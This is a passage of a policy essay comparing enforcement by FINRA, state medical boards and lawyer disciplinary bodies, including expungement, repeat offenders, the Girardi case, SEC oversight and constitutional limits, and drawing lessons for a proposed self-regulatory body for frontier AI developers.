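Better behaviour could explain some of the decline, but investors' complaints to FINRA rose from 5,472 in 2020 to 11,908 in 2024. New disciplinary actions fell from about 15 per 100 complaints to about 6. This is weak evidence of leniency, because many cases don't begin with a complaint and many complaints don't concern a member's misconduct. An increase in new investors, or in swindlers posing as real brokerages, would raise complaints even if no member misbehaved.

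FINRA now examines some firms less often, and its staff shrank from about 4,200 to 3,700 during 2025. Its Rapid Remediation Program lets firms fix certain problems informally before a formal review. That may protect customers sooner than a case that takes years, but it also removes violations from the public count.

Bars had already reached their lowest level in the table in 2023, under President Biden, so the Trump administration's preference for deregulation can explain only the latest part of a much longer decline. Ascent RegTech, which writes for regulated firms, connects the 2025 decline to that preference. Suspensions dropped by a third that year.

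### What the fines cost

Total fines are an even poorer measure of strictness than the number of cases, because one large case can change a year's total. In March 2025 FINRA fined Robinhood Financial $26 million, about a third of that year's fines, for violations that included failing to supervise paid social media influencers. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that, by Eversheds's count, fines rose by 27% that year but would have fallen by 15% without the Robinhood case. Financial Planning reported that a $24 million case against Bank of America made up more than a quarter of the 2023 total, but that fines would have risen by 19% even without it.

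Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said that some large firms find fines cheaper than compliance, and the industry's accounts make this plausible. In 2019 FINRA's members earned $43.9 billion before tax, and FINRA fined firms and individuals $39.5 million, or about nine cents for every $100 of profit. Fines were unusually low that year, but even 2016's total of $176 million would have been only 40 cents per $100 of 2019 profit.

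These averages show that fines are far too small to affect the industry as a whole, so any deterrence has to come from a fine's effect on the firm that pays it. They can't prove Bennett's point, because most of the profit belonged to firms that FINRA didn't fine, and FINRA's totals don't include what firms gained by breaking the rules.

FINRA doesn't appear to publish how much of its fines goes unpaid. A firm that wants to stay in business has a strong reason to pay, because under FINRA's *8320. Payment of Fines, Other Monetary Sanctions, or Costs* a firm that doesn't pay can lose its membership after seven days' notice. That threat doesn't affect a barred broker or a closed firm, so FINRA might collect from them only if they try to return to the industry.

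The closest published figures to a rate of unpaid fines cover awards that arbitrators order firms and brokers to pay to customers. Between 22% and 30% of those awards went uncollected each year from 2012 to 2016, nearly $200 million in all, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra unpaid arbitration increased in 2017, PIABA report finds*. Fines could be easier to collect, because FINRA can suspend whoever owes them, or harder, because the largest often fall on people who are leaving the industry anyway. The share of unpaid fines therefore can't be estimated from the share of unpaid awards.

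### Brokers who offend again

A broker's employer can also punish misconduct, and it usually acts sooner than FINRA. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied how often this happens and what becomes of the people involved. They used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database of brokers' employment and disciplinary histories, to follow people from one employer to the next. Their records covered 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*.

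About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, such as a disciplinary finding or a customer dispute that ended in a payment. The share exceeded 15% at some of the largest firms. Roughly a third of those with a record had offended more than once. Egan and colleagues estimated in a 2016 draft of their paper that someone with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

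About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those found another job in financial services within a year. So about 72 of every 100 offenders either kept their jobs or found new ones in the industry within a year. Some of those who left would have changed jobs anyway, so the figures may overstate how much employers punished misconduct.

Egan and colleagues conclude that the labour market partly undoes the discipline that firms impose. Firms with persistent misconduct also survive alongside firms with clean records. A likely reason is that some firms depend on customers who don't know BrokerCheck exists. Employers with better-informed customers have more reason to turn offenders away.

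If one firm dismisses a broker, another can hire him, and if FINRA suspends him, he can return when the suspension ends. A bar is much harder to get around. FINRA imposed fewer than 200 bars in 2025, although 7% of today's representatives would be almost 45,000 people. Most of them probably did nothing that would justify ending a career. But a third of offenders have offended more than once, and FINRA could reasonably bar more of those repeat offenders.

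### Erased records

BrokerCheck shows customers and employers only the misconduct that is still on the record. Brokers can ask arbitrators to recommend removing a complaint, a process called expungement. This is legitimate when a customer has made a false accusation or named the wrong person. But a customer who has already settled has little reason to oppose the request, so the arbitrator may hear only the broker's side.

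*Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found 6,660 requests between 2007 and 2016 to remove allegations from brokers' records, covering 12% of the allegations that customers and firms had reported. Arbitrators approved 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. Up to about a tenth of allegations could therefore have been removed from BrokerCheck, so Egan and colleagues' estimate that 7% of advisers have misconduct records is probably too low.

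Brokers who had a complaint erased were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If arbitrators had erased only false accusations, these brokers should have behaved much like other brokers. The ratio is lower than the fivefold ratio for advisers with visible records, which suggests that arbitrators erased some complaints about real misconduct and some weaker ones. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods.

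Honigsberg and Jacob also found that brokers who won expungement, which erased their record, were more likely to reoffend than similar brokers who lost. They could make this comparison because FINRA assigned arbitrators at random and some approve requests more readily than others, so chance decided whether a broker with a borderline case got a lenient arbitrator. Winning also improved brokers' long-term careers. Brokers who won may have reoffended more because a clean record gave them access to more customers, or because they came to believe that misconduct had no lasting consequences. The result applies best to borderline cases, because a broker with overwhelming evidence would win before any arbitrator.

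Arbitrators granted 59 expungements in 2015 and 545 in 2018, according to a PIABA count reported by Welsch (2021) in *Investor Complaints Are Being Erased From Advisor Records*. PIABA must have counted more narrowly than Honigsberg and Jacob, who found an average of 666 requests a year. Still, the growth was large enough to worry state regulators, who use the same records.

FINRA tightened its expungement rules in October 2023. A broker who seeks expungement in a separate case must now get the unanimous approval of three arbitrators drawn at random from a specially qualified list. State securities regulators can take part in the hearing, and requests must meet deadlines. These changes address the main weakness, which was that nobody argued against the broker's request. *Stockbroker Secrets* (2024) goes further and proposes moving expungement to FINRA's hearing panels, where the SEC and the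 federal courts could correct mistakes. Honigsberg and Jacob's data end in 2016, so they can't show whether the new rules protect investors better.

### Do large firms get gentler treatment?

FINRA counts a firm as small if it has 150 or fewer registered representatives, and as large if it has 500 or more. Executives of small firms have long complained that FINRA picks on them because they can't afford to fight back. The law firm CSG Law counted 103 formal actions against small firms in 2025, 27% more than in 2024, while actions against large firms fell by more than 30%. It also found that actions against small firms had risen by more than 90% since 2020. FINRA told InvestmentNews that the real increase was "far more modest" (*Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*, 2026).

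CSG Law is in the business of defending small firms, and its analysis advises them to prepare a vigorous defence. But Lisa Colone, its head of securities enforcement and a former chief counsel of FINRA's enforcement department, acknowledges that there could be legitimate reasons for the increase.

The count alone can't show unfair treatment. There were 2,832 small firms, so 103 actions come to 3.6 per 100 firms. Even if regulators treated all firms equally, a large firm should face more actions than a small one, because its thousands of brokers have more opportunities to break a rule than a small firm's ten. A fair test would compare the penalties that large and small firms received for similar violations.

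Stavros Gadinis, the law professor who now proposes an independent board for AI, examined the SEC's cases against investment banks and brokerages up to April 2007 in *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers* (2012). Gadinis found that defendants from big firms fared better. Cases against big firms were more likely to punish only the company and no individual, according to an abstract reprinted in Crossing Wall Street's *From the Department of No Surprise*.

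The SEC was also more likely to bring cases against big firms before its own administrative judges instead of a court, which generally meant milder consequences. *Is Investor Protection the Top Priority of SEC Enforcement?* (Gadinis, 2009), an earlier version of the study, reported that this held after accounting for the type of violation and the harm to investors. In the administrative cases, people from big firms tended to receive lighter sanctions.

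Part of this has innocent explanations. At a ten-person brokerage, the owner often committed the violation, while at a bank several departments may share the blame. A big firm may also have cooperated more or repaid customers sooner. Gadinis could adjust only for differences that appear in the case files. But big firms can also afford better lawyers, and a regulator may prefer a quick settlement to years of litigation against them.

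The finding concerns the SEC, which has no industry governors, so it shouldn't be used as evidence about FINRA. We also shouldn't assume that a government agency would treat large firms more strictly than an SRO does. Research on FINRA's dealings with the biggest firms started late. In *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers*, Tuch (2015) wrote that bankers' self-regulation had so far attracted "scant scholarly attention".

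An especially useful study would test whether a firm receives lighter penalties when one of its employees sits on FINRA's board or one of its committees. It would need to match the firm's cases with similar ones at other firms and, ideally, compare the firm's penalties before and after the employee took the seat. FINRA's yearly totals don't show which sanctioned firms had an employee in such a seat, so they can't establish whether industry governors protect their employers.

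FINRA seems to expel mainly small firms. In 2025 it expelled only Alpine Securities of Salt Lake City, whose expulsion it listed in June (FINRA, 2025). In 2026 it expelled Reid & Rudiger and barred the firm's two founders for trading excessively in customers' accounts, according to FINRA's *News Releases & Statements*. Both firms were small brokerages, but small firms make up 89% of the membership, so they would account for most expulsions even if FINRA chose firms at random.

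But misconduct also occurs at large firms. At some of the largest, more than 15% of advisers had misconduct records, over twice the average, and those firms remained in business. FINRA could reasonably have concluded that closing a firm with thousands of honest brokers would harm more customers than it protected. Without closures, though, its main penalties for large firms are fines and action against individuals.

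### When every member is large

Nearly every member of a frontier AI body would be large, so FINRA's expulsions of small firms are weak evidence of whether such a body would punish its members. FINRA's fines on its bigger members are more relevant, but they are not very encouraging. Robinhood's fine was $26 million, an amount Anthropic took in every three and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026.

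FINRA's expulsion rates would not be a useful benchmark either. At the 2025 rate, a body with twelve members would expel one about every 265 years, and at the 2017 rate about every 16 years. The public could therefore learn almost nothing about how strict the body was from a decade without an expulsion.

An AI body would have so few members that it could publish an account of every case instead of a total. It could state which rule a developer was suspected of breaking, how the suspicion arose, what penalty the staff recommended and what the panel decided, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It should include cases that it closed informally or without action. Outsiders could then see whether panels regularly reduced the penalties that staff recommended, and whether two developers that skipped the same test were treated the same. Given what Gadinis found at the SEC, the body should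 have to explain why if it punished a developer without holding any individual responsible.

The body would also need to track individuals. If a developer fired a safety officer for falsifying a test, a rival short of experienced staff might hire that person within months, as brokerages do with brokers fired for misconduct. A register like BrokerCheck would warn the rival. The history of expungement suggests that nobody should be able to get an entry deleted at a hearing where only one side appears.

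But an employer could use the register to punish someone who had reported a problem. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed still give opposite accounts of what happened, and if the register recorded only the company's account, every other developer would see it. The body should investigate a disputed dismissal itself, and let the employee answer the accusation, before publishing anything about it.

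## How often doctors and lawyers are punished

FINRA barred about one registered representative in 3,400 in 2025. In the year to June 2025, about one California doctor in 1,230 had a licence revoked or surrendered it while facing discipline or on probation, according to the Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Doctors hold eight of that board's fifteen seats and their fees supply most of its money, so a board with a majority of practitioners can remove people from the profession at a higher rate than FINRA does.

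Like FINRA's totals, these rates alone don't show how strict a regulator is. Medical boards also deal with problems that FINRA has little reason to police. Of the 126 licences California doctors lost that year, 24 were lost in cases involving illness or the doctor's own drug or alcohol use.

### From complaint to lost licence

Most complaints against doctors and lawyers end early in the process. The table shows how far complaints got at California's medical board and Virginia's state bar. The Virginia figures come from JD Supra's summary of the bar's data. Rates in brackets are per 1,000 active licence holders.

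| Stage | California doctors, 2024–25 | Virginia lawyers, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Active licence holders | 155,303 | 31,693 |
| Complaints received | 9,707 (62.5) | 3,091 (97.5) |
| Investigated after screening | 1,013 (6.5) | 651 (20.5) |
| Formally charged | 239 (1.5) | – |
| Publicly sanctioned | 364 (2.3) | 74 (2.3) |
| Licence lost | 126 (0.8) | 27 (0.9) |

California's sanctions outnumber its charges because some cases began in earlier years and a doctor can surrender a licence before the board files a charge. The sanctions total also includes 11 probationary licences for new doctors. Virginia's chief disciplinary lawyer counted 34 revocations instead of 27, which would raise the last rate to 1.1.

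California's complaint unit closed 7,584 complaints without taking them further. About a fifth fell outside the board's powers, a fifth showed no violation and a fifth lacked enough evidence. In another 1,439 cases, the person who complained stopped responding. The board often needs a patient's permission to read medical records, so a sound case can end because the patient gives up. Since January 2025, a liaison unit has offered interviews to people who complain about the quality of their care. It had completed 1,331 interviews by June 2026, according to the Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026).

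Cases pursued to the end took an average of 3.1 years from complaint to outcome in 2025–26, and most doctors can keep practising in the meantime. The board can ask a judge to suspend a doctor sooner, but it obtained only 30 such orders in 2024–25. Complaints rose by 24% in 2025–26, while the number of doctors who lost their licences rose only from 126 to 130. Few of the new complaints could have reached an outcome by then, so the difference isn't yet a sign of leniency.

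In 2018, lawyer disciplinary agencies in 45 states and the District of Columbia received 83,073 complaints, according to American Bar Association (ABA) survey figures reported in Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide*. The agencies publicly disciplined 2,872 lawyers, including 631 whom they disbarred, or 3.5 disciplined and 0.8 disbarred for every 100 complaints. The country had roughly 1.3 million lawyers, so about 2.2 per 1,000 received public discipline and 0.5 per 1,000 were disbarred.

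The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2026) gives newer figures, for 2025, that count lawyers as well as complaints. Clients and others filed grievances against 884 lawyers, fewer than 5% of those licensed, and 139 lawyers faced formal grievances. The Oklahoma Supreme Court imposed discipline in 23 cases.

Counts of public sanctions also leave out some punishments. In the ABA's survey for 2003, reported by LawSites (2005), 3,725 lawyers received public sanctions and 2,495 received private ones. A private warning may change a lawyer's behaviour, but a client choosing a lawyer can't see it.

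### Why Ohio and Indiana differ

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, ranks medical boards by how often they take serious disciplinary action. It counts actions that clearly affect a doctor's ability to practise, such as revoking, suspending or restricting a licence, and leaves out reprimands, fines and probation. The latest edition, Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, uses reports that boards must send to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database.

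| Board | Serious actions a year, 2021–23 | Doctors licensed, 2022 | Actions per 1,000 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio (1st of 54) | 96.7 | 53,110 | 1.82 |
| Wisconsin (3rd) | 48.0 | 32,165 | 1.49 |
| California M.D. board (24th) | 113.3 | 155,684 | 0.73 |
| Pennsylvania M.D. board (52nd) | 14.3 | 55,824 | 0.26 |
| Indiana (54th) | 5.3 | 32,017 | 0.17 |

The average rate for all boards was 0.81, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021. Forty of the 54 ranked boards had rates less than half of Ohio's. Oshel and Steinbrook did not rank boards with fewer than 5,000 doctors, because one or two cases would change such a board's rate too much.

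Ohio's rate was almost 11 times that of neighbouring Indiana. Ohio's doctors are unlikely to commit serious misconduct almost 11 times as often, because doctors in the two states train in similar schools and work in similar hospitals. Chance can't explain differences this large either. Wisconsin and Indiana license almost the same number of doctors, but over three years Wisconsin took 144 serious actions and Indiana took 16. Most of the difference must come from how states detect violations, respond to them or report their actions.

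Incomplete reporting can substantially lower a state's rank. Oshel and Steinbrook found that Pennsylvania's M.D. board reported 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023, and they call the trend alarming. But the Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) lists five revocations, 17 suspensions and 11 voluntary surrenders for the State Board of Medicine in 2023. Those three penalties averaged 41 a year from 2021 to 2023, or 0.73 per 1,000 doctors, which would put Pennsylvania near the middle of the ranking. The state's count may include other professions that the board licenses, so 0.73 is probably too high, but the figure of zero for 2023 is probably wrong as well.

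In Medical Economics' *Report on state-level physician discipline may be misleading by ignoring full range*, Joe Knickrehm of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the boards' national association, objected that an earlier edition of Public Citizen's report left out reprimands and fines, which he said often stop a problem before it gets worse. He added that states differ in their laws, courts and funding. Reprimands and probation don't count as serious on their own, which matters in California. In 2024–25, the state reprimanded 98 doctors and put 122 on probation without suspending them.

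States also require different levels of proof, as I.M. Matters' *States' medical boards increased disciplinary actions in 2009* (2010) noted. Some boards need to show only that misconduct was more likely than not, while others need "clear and convincing" evidence and so might have to drop a case they could win elsewhere. FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* stresses that boards must presume a doctor innocent and follow fair procedures, although they can suspend a doctor immediately if patients are in danger. A wrongly accused doctor can lose a career that took more than a decade of training to begin, which is a serious reason to want strong evidence.

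Money affects discipline too. California's medical board spent about $59.5 million on enforcement, legal work and monitoring doctors on probation in 2024–25, or roughly $164,000 for each public sanction. A small board could run out of money after a few contested cases. Law and Hansen found that boards with more staff disciplined more doctors, which supports the FSMB on this point. Public Citizen also wants boards to have more money.

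But lack of money can't excuse every omission. For $2.50 per doctor a year, the federal database will alert a board within 24 hours when a hospital disciplines one of its doctors or an insurer reports a malpractice payment. A board of Indiana's size could enroll all its doctors for about $80,000 a year. In 2023, 32 boards had no doctors enrolled in this service, and seven of those didn't search for individual doctors either.

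Humayun Chaudhry, then the FSMB's chief executive, urged people to track each state over time instead of ranking states against one another, according to HealthLeaders. Indiana also does badly by that measure. Its serious actions fell 71%, from an average of 19 a year in 2017 to 2019 to five a year in 2021 to 2023, compared with a 15% fall nationally. The pandemic may have disrupted some boards more than others, but Indiana's doctors are unlikely to have become so much better behaved in four years. The likely explanation is the state's system or its reporting.

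It makes no difference to a patient in Indiana whether lax discipline is due to a weak law or a timid board, but it matters to anyone designing a regulator. Replacing the board's doctors would do little if the law required too much evidence or the board had too few staff.

### Doctors whom hospitals had already punished

Hospital discipline cases are a better test of boards' leniency, because someone else has already found a problem. A hospital can restrict a doctor's clinical privileges (permission to treat patients there) and must report restrictions of more than 30 days to the federal database.

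Oshel and Steinbrook found that hospitals and similar organisations had reported such restrictions for 17,054 doctors since 1990. State boards had taken any action, even a reprimand, against only 51.8% of them. Hospitals had judged 933 of these doctors an immediate threat to health or safety. Boards had acted against 54.1% of those, leaving more than 400 with no recorded action by any state board.

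An earlier Public Citizen study found an even larger gap. Boards had taken no action against 55% of doctors with hospital restrictions, according to Common Dreams' *New Public Citizen Study Questions Ability of State Medical Boards to Protect* (2011). Boards may have improved a little since then, or they may have had more time to act on old reports.

Some of these doctors may not have deserved further discipline. A hospital can stop a surgeon from performing one operation without believing the surgeon should lose their licence. A board might also have investigated a doctor and found too little evidence. It is harder to think of an innocent explanation when a board ignores a doctor whom colleagues called an immediate threat.

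The pattern also appeared in cases of sexual misconduct. HealthLeaders reported that 253 doctors had hospital or malpractice reports involving sexual misconduct between 2003 and 2013, and that boards had taken no licensing action over it against 177 of them. Of 9,837 doctors with at least five malpractice payments since 1990, 75% had never faced board action. That is weaker evidence, because insurers sometimes settle claims that have little merit, and doctors in high-risk specialties attract more claims.

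Some hospitals let a doctor resign just before an investigation begins so that they have nothing to report to the database. The database therefore undercounts the doctors who worried their colleagues, and the share of those doctors who faced a board is probably lower than its records suggest.

### Lenient with colleagues, strict with outsiders

In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, counted 1,790 occupational licensing boards in the United States. State law required 1,515 of them, or 85%, to have a majority of members who worked in the profession they regulated.

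For *The Licensing Racket* (2025), Allensworth attended board meetings in Tennessee, often as one of very few outsiders. She describes doctors and nurses who kept or regained their licences after trading prescriptions for sex or running pill mills (clinics that sell opioid prescriptions). Boards were much stricter with people who worked without a licence. The board for alarm installers was ten times as likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work as on one about safety or poor service. Complaints about unlicensed work often come from licensed competitors.

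Part of that difference is innocent, because a board can prove that somebody lacks a licence by checking a list, while a complaint about bad work may need an expert to assess it. The same preference for easy cases appears in California, where 569 of the 609 citations the medical board issued in 2025–26 followed failed audits of doctors' continuing education. But ease of proof doesn't explain why a board would give a licence back after serious abuse.

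Sympathy is a more likely reason. Board members know how hard it is to build a medical career and can imagine losing their own, but they don't know the doctor's next patient. They also tend to believe that a colleague can reform. This may be true of many doctors, but patients bear the risk if the board is wrong. Boards have less sympathy for people outside the profession, especially those who compete with it for customers.

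The FSMB has faced similar criticism in its own journal. *Past Imperfect* reports that, because of its modest resources, the FSMB long relied too heavily on the profession, including the American Medical Association. The FSMB also often stayed silent about discrimination against women, people of colour, osteopaths and doctors trained abroad.

### How Tom Girardi kept his licence

The State Bar of California charged the Los Angeles lawyer Tom Girardi only after a federal judge had frozen his assets. Girardi was a prominent insider whose parties drew politicians and judges. He had won large settlements for ordinary people against big companies, and had worked on the polluted-water case behind the film *Erin Brockovich*.

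In December 2020 a judge in Chicago found that Girardi had failed to pay at least $2 million of settlement money to the families of people killed in the 2018 Lion Air crash. His firm collapsed. The State Bar charged him in March 2021, and California's supreme court disbarred him the following year. In 2024 a jury convicted him of wire fraud in a scheme that took about $15 million from clients, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison.

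The State Bar disclosed in 2022 that it had opened 205 disciplinary matters against Girardi over about 40 years, many of them about clients' money. His public record was clean until his firm collapsed. At the rate in the table, an average Virginia lawyer would attract about four complaints in 40 years. Girardi would attract more because his firm had thousands of clients, but after so many matters, someone should have read his clients' complaints together.

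The Los Angeles Times reported in 2021 that Girardi had courted State Bar officials with long lunches, parties and trips to Las Vegas. Howard Miller, a lawyer at Girardi's firm, was the State Bar's president in 2009–10. In 2010 a federal appeals court formally reprimanded Girardi over false statements made in an attempt to collect a Nicaraguan judgment against the fruit company Dole. The State Bar gave the matter to an outside lawyer, who brought no charges. Lack of evidence is a weak excuse this time, because the State Bar had the court's findings.

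The State Bar later commissioned two reviews of its conduct. The first, in 2021, found mistakes in its handling of complaints against Girardi over several decades. The second, published in 2023, found that he had cultivated State Bar employees and leaders with gifts and favours, and that some people involved in his cases had ties to him.

Some cases closed for reasons other than favouritism. Girardi paid some angry clients with money he had taken from others, and clients who have been paid have little reason to help an investigator. The State Bar also had a large backlog. But friendship and prestige can still protect a famous lawyer by making a tired investigator more willing to believe that a complaint is a misunderstanding.

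California has since changed several rules. Lawyers must register the accounts that hold clients' money, and the State Bar can check how they manage that money. Since August 2023, a lawyer who knows that another has stolen from a client or committed certain other serious misconduct must usually report it. The State Bar has also tightened its rules on conflicts of interest. Registration seems especially useful because it lets the State Bar look for missing money before a client complains. The duty to report is harder to enforce, since the State Bar would have to prove that a lawyer who stayed silent knew of the misconduct.

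### Friends in a small industry

Board members should find it easier to suspend an AI model than to revoke a doctor's licence, because AI developers are firms and a suspension doesn't end a colleague's career. A large company also has many products and can survive a penalty that would ruin one person.

Panelists could feel that sympathy again when a case concerns a person. If the body licensed safety officers, as Thomas proposes, panelists would judge people they had studied or worked with, or who might one day hire them. AI researchers change employers often, so a panelist with no financial interest in a developer could still have close friends there. Panelists should have to disclose those friendships as well as their investments.

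A developer could also offer a regulator's staff the hint of a well-paid job, early access to a new model or free computing power for their research. The regulator should ban such offers, and make anyone who closes a case against a developer wait before working for that developer.

Complaints would help an AI body much less than they help a medical board. A patient often knows that an operation went wrong, but a customer can't tell that a developer skipped a test for biological weapons. Colleagues can't be relied on to complain either. In California, only 109 of the 9,707 complaints about doctors came from other licence holders or professional groups. AI researchers who depend on a few employers may be just as reluctant to complain.

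An AI body should therefore open a case automatically whenever a government, a cloud provider or a large customer restricts a developer's model for safety reasons. Staff who close the case should have to explain why to the supervisor. Half of the doctors whom hospitals disciplined have no board action on record, and a rule like this would at least show whether anybody had looked at their cases. With only a dozen developers to follow, someone outside the enforcement staff could also read every complaint against each of them once a year, which nobody at the State Bar seems to have done for Girardi.

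## Government supervision and its legal limits

Requiring an AI body's staff to explain closed cases to a supervisor helps only if the supervisor reads the explanations and can act on them. The SEC took four decades to acquire most of its present power over the securities industry's self-regulators. An AI supervisor would need similar power from the start, partly because US courts now require some of it.

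### How the SEC took control

When Congress created the SEC in 1934, it left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman, compared the SEC's powers to a shotgun kept "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned", and said he hoped never to use them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes him in an essay on a FINRA for AI. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-governance to brokers who traded outside the exchanges by letting them form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their own members. The NASD, FINRA's predecessor, registered the following year.

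Brokers didn't have to join the NASD, but staying out was expensive because members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another. From the mid-1960s, the SEC directly regulated the brokers who stayed out. In 1983 Congress required them to join, which spared the SEC the cost of policing them.

For a long time, the SEC held back from using its power over the industry. Members of the New York Stock Exchange had agreed on minimum commissions since 1792, and the SEC tolerated this price-fixing until May 1975. In the late 1960s, many brokerages also lost track of their trades because their clerks could not keep up with the volume, and more than a hundred firms merged or failed.

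Congress responded with the 1975 amendments to the securities laws, which gave the SEC most of the control it now has over FINRA's rules and penalties. According to the Cato essay, the SEC also used informal pressure to steer these bodies. In the economists' model of government threat, the prospect of intervention can be enough to keep an SRO strict, but only if members believe in it. Brokers had little reason to believe in it after fixing their prices for 40 years under SEC supervision.

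### How well the SEC watches FINRA

Since 2010, federal law has required Congress's auditor, the GAO, to review the SEC's supervision of FINRA every three years. In 2012 the GAO found that the SEC regularly inspected FINRA's examinations and enforcement but had given little or no attention to its governance and executive pay. Both had been at issue nine years earlier in the scandal over Richard Grasso's compensation at the New York Stock Exchange. The GAO also found that FINRA didn't routinely check whether its existing rules worked.

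By 2015 the SEC was inspecting FINRA's governance, and the GAO reported that the inspections followed the SEC's own guidance. In 2021 the GAO said the SEC could do more to ensure that its oversight met its goals. These findings reflect fairly well on the SEC's procedures, but they don't show whether FINRA punishes the right firms, which is much harder to audit.

The SEC exposed serious failures at the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, but both it and FINRA missed Madoff's fraud. A supervisor can therefore miss the same misconduct as the body it oversees.

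The SEC also hears appeals only in cases where FINRA punished someone, so appeals don't reveal cases where it was too lenient. A government supervisor of an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) could look for leniency by reading the files that the SRO closed without a penalty. FINRA has too many such files for the SEC to read more than a sample, but an SRO overseeing a dozen developers would have few enough that its supervisor could read them all.

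### Why Britain replaced its self-regulators

Britain set up a two-tier system for regulating investment firms under the Financial Services Act 1986. Ministers passed their powers to the Securities and Investments Board (SIB), a private company funded by the industry. The SIB oversaw several self-regulating organisations (SROs), each covering a part of the industry and each with practitioners on its board. It approved the SROs' rules and could withdraw an SRO's recognition, but it was reluctant to do so because it would then have had to regulate that SRO's members itself.

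From 1988, employees could leave their employer's pension scheme and buy a personal pension instead. Salespeople on commission persuaded large numbers of nurses, teachers, miners and others to switch, and many of them gave up their employer's contributions and became worse off. The SROs for insurers and independent advisers were supposed to make sure customers got suitable advice, but the bad sales continued for years before the upper body ordered a review of past cases in 1994.

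Even then, firms were slow to pay. In 1997 a Treasury minister began publicly naming the slowest, and more than a million people eventually received over £11 billion in compensation. Another SRO had supervised companies that managed pension money for the publisher Robert Maxwell, who took more than £400 million from his employees' pension funds before he died in 1991.

In May 1997 the new Labour government announced that it would merge the SROs into the upper body, which became the Financial Services Authority and gained its full legal powers in December 2001. The industry lost control because the Treasury appointed the authority's board, but firms still paid for it through compulsory fees.

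The pension scandal is fairly strong evidence against hands-off supervision, but weaker evidence against self-regulation in general, because the government had also used advertising and tax incentives to encourage people to take out personal pensions. The public regulator didn't end bad selling either. When it took charge of insurance sales in 2005, banks were already selling borrowers payment protection insurance that many didn't need or couldn't claim on. The regulator was slow to stop this, and the sales went on for several more years. Compensation came to about £38 billion, though much of the selling began before 2005.

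### How much control the Constitution requires

Britain was free to choose how closely to supervise its SROs, but in the United States the private nondelegation doctrine lets private bodies use government power only under a government agency's control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry's producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. In 1940 it accepted a revised scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission made the decision.

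In 2025, the Court applied the 1940 ruling to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which relies on a private company to estimate how much phone carriers should pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. Opponents said the agency rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court answered that a private recommendation is acceptable if it can't take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026).

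An AI body's rules could probably pass this test even if its supervisor approved every one without reading it, so the constitutional minimum is far below what good supervision requires. But a statute copied from FINRA's might still be vulnerable to challenge. A FINRA rule counts as approved if the SEC misses its deadlines, and a challenger could argue that the agency never actually approved it. The AI statute would be safer if a missed deadline left the old rule in force.

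Courts have been stricter about penalties. FINRA accused Alpine Securities of disobeying an earlier order and tried to expel it through a fast-track hearing. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, and Alpine might have gone out of business before it could win an appeal. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that expelling the firm before SEC review was probably unconstitutional. It let the hearing continue but barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader challenge in June 2025. The appeals court's ruling was preliminary and concerned expulsion, so it doesn't rule out lighter penalties that take effect immediately.

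The larger conflict has been over horse racing. In 2020 Congress authorized a private authority to write and enforce national rules on doping and safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an arrangement modeled on securities regulation. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in 2022 that the FTC had too little power over the rules. Congress promptly let the FTC change them. In 2024 the court accepted that fix but struck down the authority's enforcement powers.

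The Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider its ruling in light of the phone-fund case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit again found the Authority's enforcement power unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026). The Sixth Circuit, which covers states including Ohio and Michigan, had received the same instruction but ruled against the challengers in December 2025. Its decision, *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, stressed that the FCC had kept the final decision over the phone fund. In May 2026 Oklahoma asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Until the Supreme Court settles the question, the same enforcement power can be lawful in Ohio but unlawful in Texas, which is in the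 Fifth Circuit.

In its 2024 ruling, the Fifth Circuit distinguished the horseracing authority from FINRA because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself and take enforcement away from FINRA. Thomas gives the government the same powers over his proposed AI body and warns that giving that body exclusive enforcement power would raise nondelegation problems. These powers also help with Alpine's complaint, since the government could withdraw a dangerous model immediately, while a private body might have to wait for review. Hassabis's plan is more open to legal challenge because models would eventually have to pass his body's assessment before reaching the US market, and he hasn't said whether a federal agency would confirm each refusal.

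### A supervisor the president controls

These cases all assume an agency that exercises its own judgment. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. By law, he could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this protection was unconstitutional because the FTC wields executive power and the Constitution gives all of that power to the president. They overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

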